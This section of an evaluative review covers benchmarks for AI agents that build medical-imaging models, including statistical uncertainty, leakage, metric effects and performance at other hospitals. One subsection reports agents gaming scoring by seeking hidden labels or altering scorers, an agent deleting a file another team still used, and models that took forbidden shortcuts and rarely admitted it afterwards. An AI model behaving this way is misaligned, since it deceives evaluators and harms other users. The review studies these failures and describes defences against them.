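If the modality itself decided the difficulty, an agent's results should be similar across tasks that use the same kind of image. AMID's results on ReX-MLE vary widely within each of the three modalities with more than one task. The shares here divide AMID's score on each task by that of the winning human entry, using the figures that Liu and colleagues report:

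| Modality | Tasks | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 6 | 45% (artery connections) | 100% (image quality) |
| MRI | 7 | 52% (artery connections) | 90% (stroke damage) |
| Pathology | 4 | 72% (tissue types) | 105% (ten types of nuclei) |
| Dental X-ray | 1 | 122% | 122% |
| Microscopy | 1 | 102% | 102% |
| Ultrasound | 1 | 21% | 21% |

The brain-artery tasks allow a fairer comparison because four of them come in both CT and MRI versions. AMID scored 0.03 to 0.13 higher on MRI in all four pairs. The winning human teams also did better on MRI in all four, so the CT versions are probably harder for both people and agents. One likely reason is that bone and dye-filled arteries both look bright on CT. The type of task mattered more than the modality, since AMID's score fell by about 0.30 on both kinds of scan when the task changed from outlining the arteries to naming their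 connections.

Ultrasound is harder to judge because its only task is image enhancement, so we can't tell whether agents are bad at ultrasound or at enhancement. A segmentation task on ultrasound would help separate the two.

File formats explain some of the early failures. Rating CT image quality is the only ReX-MLE task that needs just a single table of predictions, and it was among the older agents' best results. Kenia and colleagues suggest that the simple submission helped, although they also suspect that overall image statistics are enough for a good score. Agents scored close to zero on a tissue segmentation task in MLE-bench, even though it also asks for a single table. They had to write each outline as a string of numbers, which is easy to get wrong.

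The same agents matched or beat the human reference at detecting cancer in pathology images when the competition supplied small tiles already cut from the slides. This suggests that agents have little difficulty with stained tissue when the tiling and output format are already taken care of.

Training time seems to matter less than expected, at least for the older agents. On the stroke damage task, tripling the time raised ML-Master's Dice score from 0.00 to 0.36, about half the gain from switching to Claude. On dental X-rays, no scaffold exceeded 0.10 even with three days. The longer runs included no pathology or ultrasound task, so they can't be used to test the claim that ultrasound enhancement needs more training.

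The metric can make a task look much harder than it is. AMID beat the winning team with an F1 score of 0.28 on ten types of cell nuclei. Macro-F1 counts rare types as much as common ones, so a model that scores 0.70 on each of three common types and 0.10 on each of seven rare ones would also average 0.28.

HealthAgentBench's strict pass rules have a similar effect. A knee MRI task has six yes-or-no answers, and all must be right. If an agent gets each answer right 75% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass about 18% of the tasks (0.75⁶), close to the best agents' two in ten. The rule for tumour areas allows some errors. Sonnet 5.5 passed one of those tasks with seven wrongly marked tiles and one missed tile. The pass rates of 77% for tumour areas and 10% for knee MRI therefore exaggerate the difference in how well agents read the two kinds of image.

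## How reliable are the scores as measurements?

Large differences between agents on these benchmarks are probably real, but chance could explain many of the smaller ones. A score can also be too high because the test set shares patients with the training data, or because the language model was trained on the winning solution. Repeating the test would not reveal either problem.

### What a handful of runs can show

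An agent that passes five runs out of five has a measured success rate of 100%, but its true rate, the share it would pass over very many runs, could be much lower. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time will still pass all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If $\hat p$ is the share of $n$ runs that passed and $z$ is 1.96, its two ends are

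$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For five passes out of five, the 95% Wilson interval for the pass rate runs from 57% to 100%. GPT-4.1 passed 33 of 35 checks in FedAgentBench's histopathology environment, which gives an interval of 81% to 98%.

The second interval is too narrow because the formula assumes 35 independent results. Saha and colleagues pooled seven agent roles over five runs of one task, and a problem that trips up one agent may also trip up the next. If results come in groups of $m$ with an average correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the sample is worth only

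$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With a correlation of 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 35 checks are worth 12.5 and the interval widens to between 69% and 99%. With a correlation of 1, they are worth five.

Pooling also hides how often the whole pipeline works, which is the result that matters most to a hospital. GPT-4.1 failed once at reading data cards and once at choosing an algorithm. If each run continued through all seven stages, four of the five runs succeeded throughout if both failures were in the same run, and three did if they were in different runs. The interval for the success rate is 38% to 96% with four successes and 23% to 88% with three.

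Some of the pooled checks also add the same points to every model's score, since every model passed the first role every time. Two Gemma models passed nothing else and still scored 14%, so 14% is effectively the minimum score.

The same formula gives these intervals for other published results:

| Benchmark and agent | Passes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| M3Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66 of 70 | 86–98% |
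| M3Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 of 70 | 81–95% |
| M3Bench, GPT-4o | 57 of 70 | 71–89% |
| M3Bench, Qwen 2.5 Max | 29 of 70 | 31–53% |
| M3Bench, M3Builder in the scaffold comparison | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| M3Bench, best coding assistant | 11 of 28 | 24–58% |
| HealthAgentBench, Opus 5.5 | 43 of 75 | 46–68% |
| HealthAgentBench, GPT-6 Astra | 38 of 75 | 40–62% |
| HealthAgentBench, Opus 5 | 24 of 75 | 23–43% |

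The M3Bench intervals are probably also somewhat too narrow, since each model ran the same 14 tasks several times. Even so, the top three models are clearly ahead of Qwen, and M3Builder is clearly ahead of the coding assistants. The scores are too close to separate the two Claude models, or to separate M3Builder with the instruction to check its own work (23 passes) from M3Builder without it (22 passes). Without the example workflows, M3Builder had 16 passes, with an interval of 39% to 73%, so the effect of removing them is uncertain.

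The gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o is less certain, because their intervals overlap slightly. In Feng and colleagues' results, Claude passed more runs than GPT-4o on eight tasks, fewer on one, and the same number on five. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would happen only about 4% of the time. Claude's lead is probably real, although three of its nine extra passes came from one dataset, ADNI.

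On HealthAgentBench, the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is too large to be due to chance, but Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be. Readers can check both comparisons using the Wilson intervals that Liu and colleagues at Microsoft plot beside the scores.

ReX-MLE has only one run per scaffold and task, so readers can't tell how much of a score on a given task reflects the scaffold's ability and how much is luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead repeats identical runs of coding agents on a single task to estimate how much their results vary. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of models built from tabular data, reports the median of five runs. The median is safer to report than the best run, because an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five runs.

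### Images of one patient in both sets

If a dataset has several images per patient and an agent splits it at random by image, most validation images will come from patients who also have images in the training set. Suppose 85% of images go to training and 15% to validation. If a patient has two images and one is in the validation set, the chance that the other is in the training set is 85%. With three images, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.15² ≈ 98%.

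The network can then recognise the patient, perhaps from the skin around the lesion or the camera's lighting, and repeat the diagnosis it learned. Suppose a model is right about 70% of images from new patients and 95% of images from patients it has seen (these rates are invented). If half of the images come from patients with two images and the rest from patients with one, 42.5% of validation images have a partner in training. The measured accuracy is

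$$0.425 \times 0.95 + 0.575 \times 0.70 = 0.81$$

A split by patient would have given 70%. The faulty split also misdirects the search, because an agent that tries dozens of changes and keeps those that raise the score will favour changes that help the network recognise patients.

Moris and Orlando faced this problem with PUMA and MILK10k, which lack patient identifiers, but could keep each slide's images together in MIDOG25. The scores later fell by different amounts on new test data:

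| Task | Split | Validation score | Test score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, nuclei detection | By image | 0.717 | 0.624 | 13% |
| MILK10k, skin lesions | By image | 0.528 | 0.490 | 7% |
| PUMA, tissue segmentation | By image | 0.732 | 0.691 | 6% |
| MIDOG25, dividing cells | By slide | 0.855 | 0.847 | 1% |

Leakage would produce this pattern, but other causes are possible. The first three tests used the organisers' hidden data, while the MIDOG25 test set came from the same public release as its training data. Choosing the best of many experiments also inflates a validation score, especially when the validation set is as small as PUMA's 31 images. Isolating the effect of leakage would require splitting one dataset both ways and training the same model on each split.

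The hidden test data protected Moris and Orlando's published rankings despite the fault in their own split. M3Bench has less protection because its agents divide the data into training and test sets themselves, and a careless split could let an agent pass. AMID's reviewer checks the split before accepting a score, but it can't group images by patient if the dataset doesn't identify the patients.

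### Different test cases for agents and people

The competitions' test sets are private, so Kenia and colleagues had to test agents on public cases. As a result, an agent and a human team of equal skill could get different scores.

Agents' scores could be biased in either direction. Agents have fewer cases to train on, which should lower their scores. But their test may be easier, because its cases come from the same pool as the training cases, whereas a private test set may include other scanners or hospitals. Agents can also use methods and pretrained models that appeared after the competition closed.

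On the three tasks with official tests, Moris and Orlando's scores fell by 6% to 13%, which gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. AMID matched or beat the human winner on four ReX-MLE tasks. A fall of 6% would put it behind on three of them: cells, the ten types of nuclei and CT image quality. After a fall of 13%, it would still lead on dental X-rays.

That comparison is probably too harsh on AMID, because some of the fall in Moris and Orlando's scores came from choosing the best validation result, which a separate test set avoids. Still, AMID's three narrow results are weak evidence that it equals the best human teams. Liu and colleagues, who built AMID, call the human scores only an approximate reference. But they also describe the nuclei result as first in the official track, even though AMID was evaluated on a different test.

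Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Moris and Orlando had only 205 labelled PUMA images in total. A benchmark drawn from a pool of that size can have at most a few dozen test images, so a handful of difficult ones could change the result.

The best remedy is to give agents and people the same hidden test, as Moris and Orlando did by submitting to the official PUMA and MILK10k servers. *CoMind* (2025) describes an agent system that entered eight ongoing Kaggle competitions. These results are easier to interpret but harder to repeat, because competitions end and organisers may close the servers.

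### Has the language model already seen the solution?

A language model's training data may include a competition's papers, forum posts and winning code. The model could then reproduce a good method that it would not have found by itself, and it might do worse on a hospital's own problem, for which nobody has published a solution. *AgentGA* (2026), which presents a system for evolving machine-learning code, describes this as a weakness of Kaggle-style benchmarks. Comparing two scaffolds that run the same language model reduces this problem, since both have the same prior exposure, but one scaffold may benefit more from that exposure than the other. *AgentGA* states that the effect on such comparisons has not been measured.

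Two groups looked for signs of copying in MLE-bench. *MLE-STAR* (2025) made 75 pairs by matching its agent's final programs with 25 top discussions from seven competitions. It then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the program in each pair was similar to the discussion, and the model judged the program sufficiently new in all 75. The sample is small, and the judge is from the same model family as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the programs.

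*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes a larger test on 30 MLE-bench tasks. The researchers used Dolos, a program that detects similar source code, to compare an agent's programs with 1,350 human solutions, for a total of 924,750 pairs. To set the thresholds, they measured the similarity between human solutions that different people had written independently. They would flag a pair only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of those human pairs on both the share of matching code and the longest matching passage, and no pair did.

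This is good evidence that the agent did not copy code, but weaker evidence that it did not reuse ideas. By definition, 5% of the human pairs exceed each threshold, so the agent's code may look unlike anything a person writes. A model could also remember which network won a competition and write its own code for it, and Dolos would find no match.

Kenia and colleagues accept that the language models in ReX-MLE may have seen competition solutions, but argue that this did not lead to working programs. Their experiment supports this argument, since agents often did no better when they were given the winners' reports. But the argument gets weaker as agents improve, because an agent that can carry out a complex method gains more from remembering it.

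Using new data avoids most of these problems. *TML-Bench* includes only competitions that began in late October 2025 or later, tests only models whose training data ends before then, and turns off internet access. In medical imaging, the most direct evidence still comes from Cao and colleagues, whose agents did no worse on newer datasets. Later models may have trained on data that is new today, so each generation of models needs a fresh set.

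AMID builds on public pretrained networks, such as Cellpose-SAM and UNI, whose training data could also have included some of ReX-MLE's public test images. This would give AMID an advantage that its developers might not notice. There is no evidence that this happened, but checking the language model's training dates would not rule it out.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

An agent can also get a high score without doing the work, for example by finding the hidden labels or changing the scoring program. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broad and includes harmful actions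 that would not raise a benchmark score. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* reports similar behaviour in machine-learning agents. On DeltaML-Bench, where agents try to improve published models, one family of agents gamed the task in up to 47.9% of cases. Asking an agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, all five models took forbidden shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models described this as wrong less than half the time.

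These rates don't apply directly to medical imaging, but anyone can download the labels of ReX-MLE's test cases, so an agent with unrestricted web access could find the answers while searching for ordinary information about the dataset. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination", meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the real situation.

HealthAgentBench tries to stop agents from finding the answers instead of solving the tasks. The labels and scoring code are never in the agent's workspace, and a separate program uses them to score the work after the agent has finished. The Microsoft team replaced patient and study identifiers with neutral ones and removed dataset names from image files, which makes it harder to look up a case. Agents have no web tools, and their only internet connection is to the language model.

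The team also ran several agents on each task before adding it to the benchmark, then read the transcripts with the help of a language model. If an agent had found a shortcut, such as a scoring script left in its workspace by mistake, they redesigned the task. Combining several questions into one pass-or-fail result also makes a task hard to pass by guessing. Random answers on a knee MRI task would pass only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

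A separate scorer also protects the scores from honest mistakes. In two runs, GPT-5.6-sol made small errors when calculating a survival metric. The benchmark recalculated the scores from the saved predictions, so the errors could not affect the result.

### When a language model does the marking

Kenia and colleagues had GPT-5 mark each of 13 winning practices as present or absent in the agents' logs, and told it to count only explicit evidence. They considered it impractical to mark 60 logs by hand, and they don't report checking a sample of GPT-5's marks against a person's.

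The published figures are hard to interpret. R&D-Agent scored 0.663 for domain knowledge, but an average of 20 yes-or-no marks must be a multiple of 0.05. The prompt refers to a "log section", so GPT-5 probably marked each log in parts and the researchers averaged the results. If so, a scaffold that mentions a method in every part of its log would score higher than one that applied it once. That may help explain why R&D-Agent, which has a separate module for ideas, scored so much higher than the others.

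The paper also describes the judge's input inconsistently, with the logs excluding code in one passage and including it in others. This matters because an agent might combine several models in its code without describing the step in words. The finding that agents hardly ever combined models is plausible, but someone needs to check it against the code.

A specialist could check the 130 marks in ten logs fairly quickly. If the specialist agreed with GPT-5 on 117 of them, the agreement rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 94%. That would be precise enough to show whether GPT-5's marking was broadly right, although marks from the same log are not fully independent.

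Other groups have checked their judges against human review. UK AISI, which also ran the cybersecurity tests, uses a language model to find cheating in agents' logs. It tested the model on cases that people had already identified, and it treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that it reported.

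A wrong mark in ReX-MLE affects only the explanation of why agents failed, because ordinary code calculates their scores. In AutoMedBench, a language model's grades make up 37.5% of the overall score. HealthAgentBench also uses an automated judge for its ten tasks on correcting chest X-ray reports, and if that judge were too lenient, it would directly raise an agent's score.

### How rankings change with the metric

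ReX-MLE's percentile averages an agent's rank over several metrics, so agents with very different Dice scores can get the same percentile. On the stroke task, R&D-Agent had a Dice score of 0.04 after three days and ML-Master running Claude had one of 0.65, but both placed at the 25th percentile. The task has four metrics, including the error in the number of damaged areas. An agent that ranks first on one metric and behind all ten human teams on the other three has a mean rank of (1 + 11 + 11 + 11)/4 = 8.5, which puts it at the 25th percentile.

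A nearly empty outline can score higher than a much better one. One of the metrics for outlining brain arteries on MRI counts wrong contacts between neighbouring vessels. AIDE outlined almost nothing correctly (its Dice score was 0.01) but ranked sixth on that metric, presumably because missing vessels can't touch the wrong neighbour. R&D-Agent had a Dice score of 0.50 but came last on every metric, and its percentile was 0%, compared with 10% for AIDE.

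The human rankings also depend on the metric. The winning team in DENTEX came first on average precision but seventh on one measure of diagnosis. The winner of the stroke challenge ranked second on two metrics, fourth on one and sixth on the other. Different metrics or weights could easily have produced another winner.

Small differences in score can also produce large differences in rank. The CT image quality task has only six human entries, so moving up one place raises the percentile by 17 points. When R&D-Agent had three days instead of one, its score rose from 2.66 to 2.70 and its percentile from 50% to 83%.

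*TML-Bench* avoids ranks, but its scores still depend on which models are compared. It rescales each competition's results so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Three models with AUROCs of 0.900, 0.905 and 0.910 would get 0, 0.5 and 1, although they are almost equally good. If a fourth model with an AUROC of 0.700 were added, the same three would get 0.95, 0.98 and 1.

Kenia and colleagues publish the separate metrics as well as the percentiles. A hospital that wants to measure the volume of stroke damage could therefore compare agents on volume error alone, and one that wants to find every damaged area could use the lesion F1 score.

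## Does a good benchmark score predict performance in other hospitals?

A good benchmark score is evidence that an agent can build a model that works on cases like those the model was trained on. It is much weaker evidence that the model will work at other hospitals, where few researchers have tested agent-built models. In the most direct test, an agent-built model for finding collapsed lungs on chest X-rays did poorly at a hospital in Japan. A second version did much better after a clinician warned the agent about a misleading feature of the images. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an agent-built model improves doctors' decisions or patients' health.

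### From score to patient

Four steps separate an agent's score from a benefit to patients:

| Step | What has to be true | Tests on agent-built models |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's score to the model's quality | Agents with high scores build accurate models | Many, on public data |
| From the model's quality to a new site | The model stays accurate on another hospital's patients | A few, all on stored data |
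| From the new site to clinicians' decisions | Doctors make better decisions because of the model | None known |
| From decisions to patients | Those decisions improve patients' health | None known |

Any step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. An accurate model changes nothing if it flags only patients doctors already suspect are ill, and a better diagnosis may not help a patient whose illness has no effective treatment.

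Some benchmarks, such as FedAgentBench, never score the finished model. Benchmarks that measure accuracy usually report an average, which can hide many failures. Cao and colleagues count an outline as failed if its Dice score is below 0.5. In the 2D tasks, the best agent-built programs failed on 24% of the outlines, compared with 26% for nnU-Net. The agent-built programs' failure rate ranged from 0% on one set of heart ultrasound images to 74% on narrowed coronary arteries.

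### What changes between hospitals

A distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was developed on. Another hospital may have a different brand of scanner, older patients, or doctors who order the scan for different reasons. The disease may also be much rarer there, which makes a positive result more likely to be false even if the model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

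Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of ill patients, and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, the chance that a positive result is right is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

Here are the results for 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic, where 30% have the disease, and in a screening programme, where 1% do:

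| | Specialist clinic | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 270 of 300 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 70 of 700 | 99 of 990 |
| Positive results that are right | 270 of 340 (79%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

Benchmarks often use data with far more disease than a hospital would see. The M3Bench card for ADNI, for instance, specifies balanced classes. If a model's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are the same in both settings, a larger share of its positive predictions will be false in the hospital, and a benchmark that reports only those three measures would not show this.

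The model's risk estimates would also be wrong. If illness looks the same in both places, a patient with a 50% risk at the clinic would have only about a 2% risk in the screening programme. The clinic's model would still output 50% unless someone recalibrated it.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. A referral hospital tends to see more advanced disease, which is usually easier to detect, so a model built there may miss more of the early cases that a local clinic sees.

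### Shortcut learning

A model can also rely on a feature that happens to correlate with the disease in its training data. This is called shortcut learning, and it can produce a high score even if the model cannot recognise the disease itself.

The best-known example in chest X-rays is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). They trained networks on images from two US hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, probably from cues such as the scanner's processing and the markers staff place in the picture.

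A model could score well just by identifying which hospital system an image came from. Ranking every image from the first system above every image from the second would give an AUROC of about 0.86 on the combined data, but only 0.5 within either system. The network trained on both systems had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from them and 0.82 on images from a third. The drop is what one would expect if the network used this shortcut, but it doesn't prove that it did.

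Hospital records contain subtler shortcuts. Epic, a US company that sells medical-record software, developed a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for an early version, according to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). An outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found an AUROC of 0.63.

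Part of the problem may be that the records include doctors' reactions to the illness. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests, and a model can learn that patients with those orders often have sepsis. In another evaluation cited by Yang and colleagues, the early model had an AUROC of 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions that also came before the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, when a warning would have been most useful, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

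An updated version of Epic's model largely avoided this weakness. Its AUROCs were 0.82 to 0.92, and they fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when evaluators excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test.

Using such orders is not data leakage, because they are in the record when the model makes its prediction. A leakage check would therefore not flag them. An agent that keeps any feature that raises the AUROC will tend to keep them, unless it is told when doctors need the prediction.

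### Agent-built models at other sites

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from AutoMedImg, comes closest to testing an agent-built imaging model at multiple sites. A clinician describes the model they want in ordinary language, and Claude Opus 4.6 builds it in up to 30 rounds of changes. One request was for a model that detects pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on chest X-rays.

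Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, a tube that removes air from the chest. The drain is visible on later X-rays, so a model can score well by detecting drains, although those patients have already been diagnosed. A clinician pointed this out and asked the agent to make the model less dependent on drains. The training data, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), did not record which patients had drains. The agent proposed training a second model to detect drains, then used its output to balance the training images and to penalise the main model for learning about drains.

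Zhao and colleagues compared this model with a version built without the clinician's request. These are the AUROCs on images without a drain, which are the ones that matter for a new diagnosis:

| Test data | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya hospital | 0.701 | 0.898 |

The improvement at Nagoya is very large, and the score also rose in the other patient groups tested, including one from a hospital in Aachen. SIIM-ACR is weaker evidence than the other two because its images come from the same NIH collection as the training data. The agent's own detector also predicted the drain labels. It was 97% accurate on a test set, but nobody checked its labels by hand at the other sites.

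Testing at new hospitals might not have exposed this shortcut. Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains could keep a good overall AUROC at every hospital. To find the problem, someone would have to suspect that the model relies on drains and separately score the images without them.

At its default threshold, the final model finds about 60% of pneumothorax cases and correctly clears 84% of healthy patients. If 5% of patients had a pneumothorax, only about one in six positive results would be correct. Six clinicians who tried the system generally liked working with it, but three said that its models would need extensive external testing before clinical use.

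*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026; not the M3Builder team) reports a similar problem with a model built from written notes. In the paper's system, HACHI, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about each patient, and ordinary software combines the answers into a risk score. Doctors and data scientists review the result after each round. One of the HACHI models predicts which children with a head injury have a brain injury.

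The first version of the model had an AUROC of 0.92, but one of its five questions was whether the child had a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn that from a CT scan, and the model is supposed to help them decide whether to order one. The team found that many children had already been diagnosed at other hospitals, and removed those children from the data. The AUROC fell only to 0.90, so the team could hardly have found the error from the score alone.

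The third version also had an AUROC of 0.90, but this combined 0.93 at the first campus with 0.71 at the second. The first campus supplied three quarters of the patients and receives more severe injuries. Loss of consciousness, the model's strongest predictor, worked well there but not at the second campus. After the team gave both campuses equal weight, the AUROC rose to 0.80 at the second campus and stayed at 0.93 at the first. Both campuses were in the development data, so these figures don't measure how well the model would do at a new hospital.

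Performance doesn't always fall on new patients. HACHI's model for kidney injury after surgery had an AUROC of 0.73 on its validation data and 0.76 on patients from a later period at the same centre. In Auto-MD-bench, performance at new hospitals stayed about the same for predicting deaths in intensive care but fell sharply for predicting sepsis. Because results vary this much, a hospital can't predict how well a model will perform there by lowering the published score by a standard amount.

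### MIDOG25 across scanners

Moris and Orlando give the most detailed results on how an agent-built pathology model handles different equipment. Their MIDOG25 model classifies dividing cells as normal or atypical. On the test set, its F1 score for atypical cells was 0.746 overall and ranged from 0.694 to 0.807 across scanners. Across animal species, it ranged only from 0.731 to 0.764. (These appear to be scores for the atypical class alone, which is why they are lower than the macro-F1 of 0.847 for the same model.)

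The model's performance did not collapse on any scanner, which is encouraging. The gap between the best and worst scanners could be partly chance, but Moris and Orlando give no confidence intervals to help judge this. If a scanner had 40 atypical cells in the test set and the model found 30, the 95% interval for its recall would run from 60% to 86%. Moris and Orlando left out one scanner because it had only one atypical cell.

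The test slides come from the same public release as the training slides, which makes the test weaker than external validation. The training set can include other slides from the same scanner, so the test measures how well the model performs on new slides from scanners that were probably in its training data. A better test would be to leave out all the slides from one scanner, train on the rest, and repeat this for each scanner, which would need no new data.

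Data from one release also tend to share their labelling rules. If the annotators called borderline cells atypical, a model that copied this habit would do well on the test and badly in a laboratory with stricter pathologists. The organisers have already located the dividing cells, whereas a laboratory would need a person or another program to find them first. External validation on slides from an unconnected laboratory would test the effect of all of these differences at once.

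### A benchmark with unseen machines

Engineers who predict equipment failures face much the same problem, because a model built on some machines has to work on others. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) describes NextUnit-Bench, a November 2026 benchmark that tests agents under this condition. It uses 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, batteries, jet engines and wind turbines.

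The agent receives a task description and labelled data from some of the machines. It has two hours to deliver a working program. During that time, it can check that the program runs, but it gets no information about its accuracy on the hidden machines. The evaluator then seals the program and runs it offline on machines that the agent never saw. If *E* is the program's error and *B* is the error of a simple baseline, the score is

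$$S = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{E}{B}\right)$$

For AUROC, the error is one minus the score. A program with an AUROC of 0.88 against a baseline of 0.80 would get 100 × (1 − 0.12/0.20) = 40.

GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 43, while two conventional packages that search for models automatically scored below 20. Astra's own methods also usually beat the published methods that it implemented faithfully. On one bearing dataset, three methods with published accuracies of at least 99.7% reached 58% to 67% when tested on bearings left out of training. Chen and colleagues could not confirm this comparison because they could not obtain the original data splits.

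Even Astra produced a program worse than the baseline in five of 58 runs. The formula scores each of these runs as zero, however bad the program was. When Chen and colleagues allowed scores down to −100, Astra's average fell to 34 and Kimi K3 took first place with 38. A hospital should care about this version of the score because a good model at one site doesn't undo the harm a bad one does at another.

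A medical version could give an agent data from several hospitals and send the sealed program it builds to other hospitals, which would run it on their own patients' data and return only the scores. The evaluator would need many hospitals that label their cases in the same way, because a program that passed at all five hidden hospitals could still plausibly fail at four in ten hospitals.

Hiding some sites would still not catch every shortcut. In the data on air-handling units, which ventilate buildings, researchers had introduced faults in every unit on the same schedule. Most of the leading agents found that the time alone predicted a fault, and their programs scored well on unseen units because those followed the same schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less. Chest drains are a similar shortcut in medical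 data, so a hospital benchmark would also need tests that remove or change suspicious features.

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent could make general models less necessary by building a new model for each setting. A hospital could have an agent train a model on its own patients instead of importing one. The results support giving the agent access to local data, because Astra's score fell from 44 to 30 when it had to plan its method without seeing any data values. But a small hospital may have too few labelled cases of a rare disease, and every new model would need its own validation. Qwen3.6, an open model small enough to run on site, scored only 14 and delivered nothing usable in 29% of its runs.

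### Does the benchmark measure the right ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists have long examined the construct validity of intelligence tests. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test medical benchmarks in the same way before drawing conclusions from the scores.

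Their example is MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. They matched each question to ten real patient notes from one medical centre that involved the same drug or diagnosis, then gave both to several language models. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 answered about 54% of the exam questions and 48% of the real cases correctly. A correct exam answer barely helped predict GPT-4's success on the matching cases, since its accuracy on those was 29%, compared with 28% on all cases.

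Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between exam and real-world performance as modest, which seems to overstate it. The rank correlation across the seven models in their results table is about −0.04, so a model's exam rank was no help in predicting its rank on real cases. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, though, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes. The matching was also rough, because two patients with the same diagnosis can need very different reasoning.

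MedQA tests a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's ability to build models, but the same checks apply to both kinds of benchmark. The most important is whether the score predicts results outside the test. Researchers could have ten agents each build a model for the same disease, run all ten models at several new hospitals, and see whether the agents with the best benchmark scores also built the models that performed best there. Nobody appears to have done this with medical images.

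A benchmark's tasks should also cover the whole job. ReX-MLE, for example, leaves out choosing a dataset and reconciling labels. Two tests of the same ability should rank agents in a similar order, but M3Bench and FedAgentBench rank the three language models they share in opposite orders. Either at least one of them measures general skill at building medical models poorly, or the two measure different skills.

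The problem extends well beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. It warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to represent can lead to unsupported claims, and it includes a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

Defenders of benchmarks usually argue that a benchmark can be useful without predicting performance in a hospital. Alaa and colleagues partly agree, noting that most researchers can't embed a model in a health system and that benchmarks remain the easiest way to reproduce results and compare models. If two agents receive the same data and time, the one that builds the better model is a sensible first choice, even if both models would do worse in other hospitals.

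That argument assumes that both agents' models would lose about the same amount of performance. This assumption failed on the air-handling data, where the leading agents scored far higher than the small open models with the clocks intact, but the gap almost disappeared after the clocks were shifted. Agents that are better at finding patterns are also better at finding shortcuts, so a ranking is least reliable when the dataset contains a strong shortcut.

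Benchmarks are more dependable for finding failures than for predicting success in other hospitals. Kenia and colleagues designed ReX-MLE to expose problems such as stopping training too early, preparing images wrongly and using invalid evaluation procedures. If an agent's model can't outline an aorta on clean public scans, it is very unlikely to do so on a hospital's own scans. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject an agent, while a high score mainly justifies further testing.

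### Evidence from live use

Tests on stored data can miss problems that a model would face in a new hospital. Images may arrive late or in an unexpected format, and a result may appear only after the doctor has made a decision. In a silent trial, a hospital runs a finished model on new patients as they arrive but hides the predictions from the doctors. This shows how the model performs in real conditions without affecting care.

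*STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Only one appears to have tested a model for slides with the standard pink and purple stain. None of the agent-built models described here has been through a silent trial, although their developers could arrange one for less than the cost of a clinical trial.

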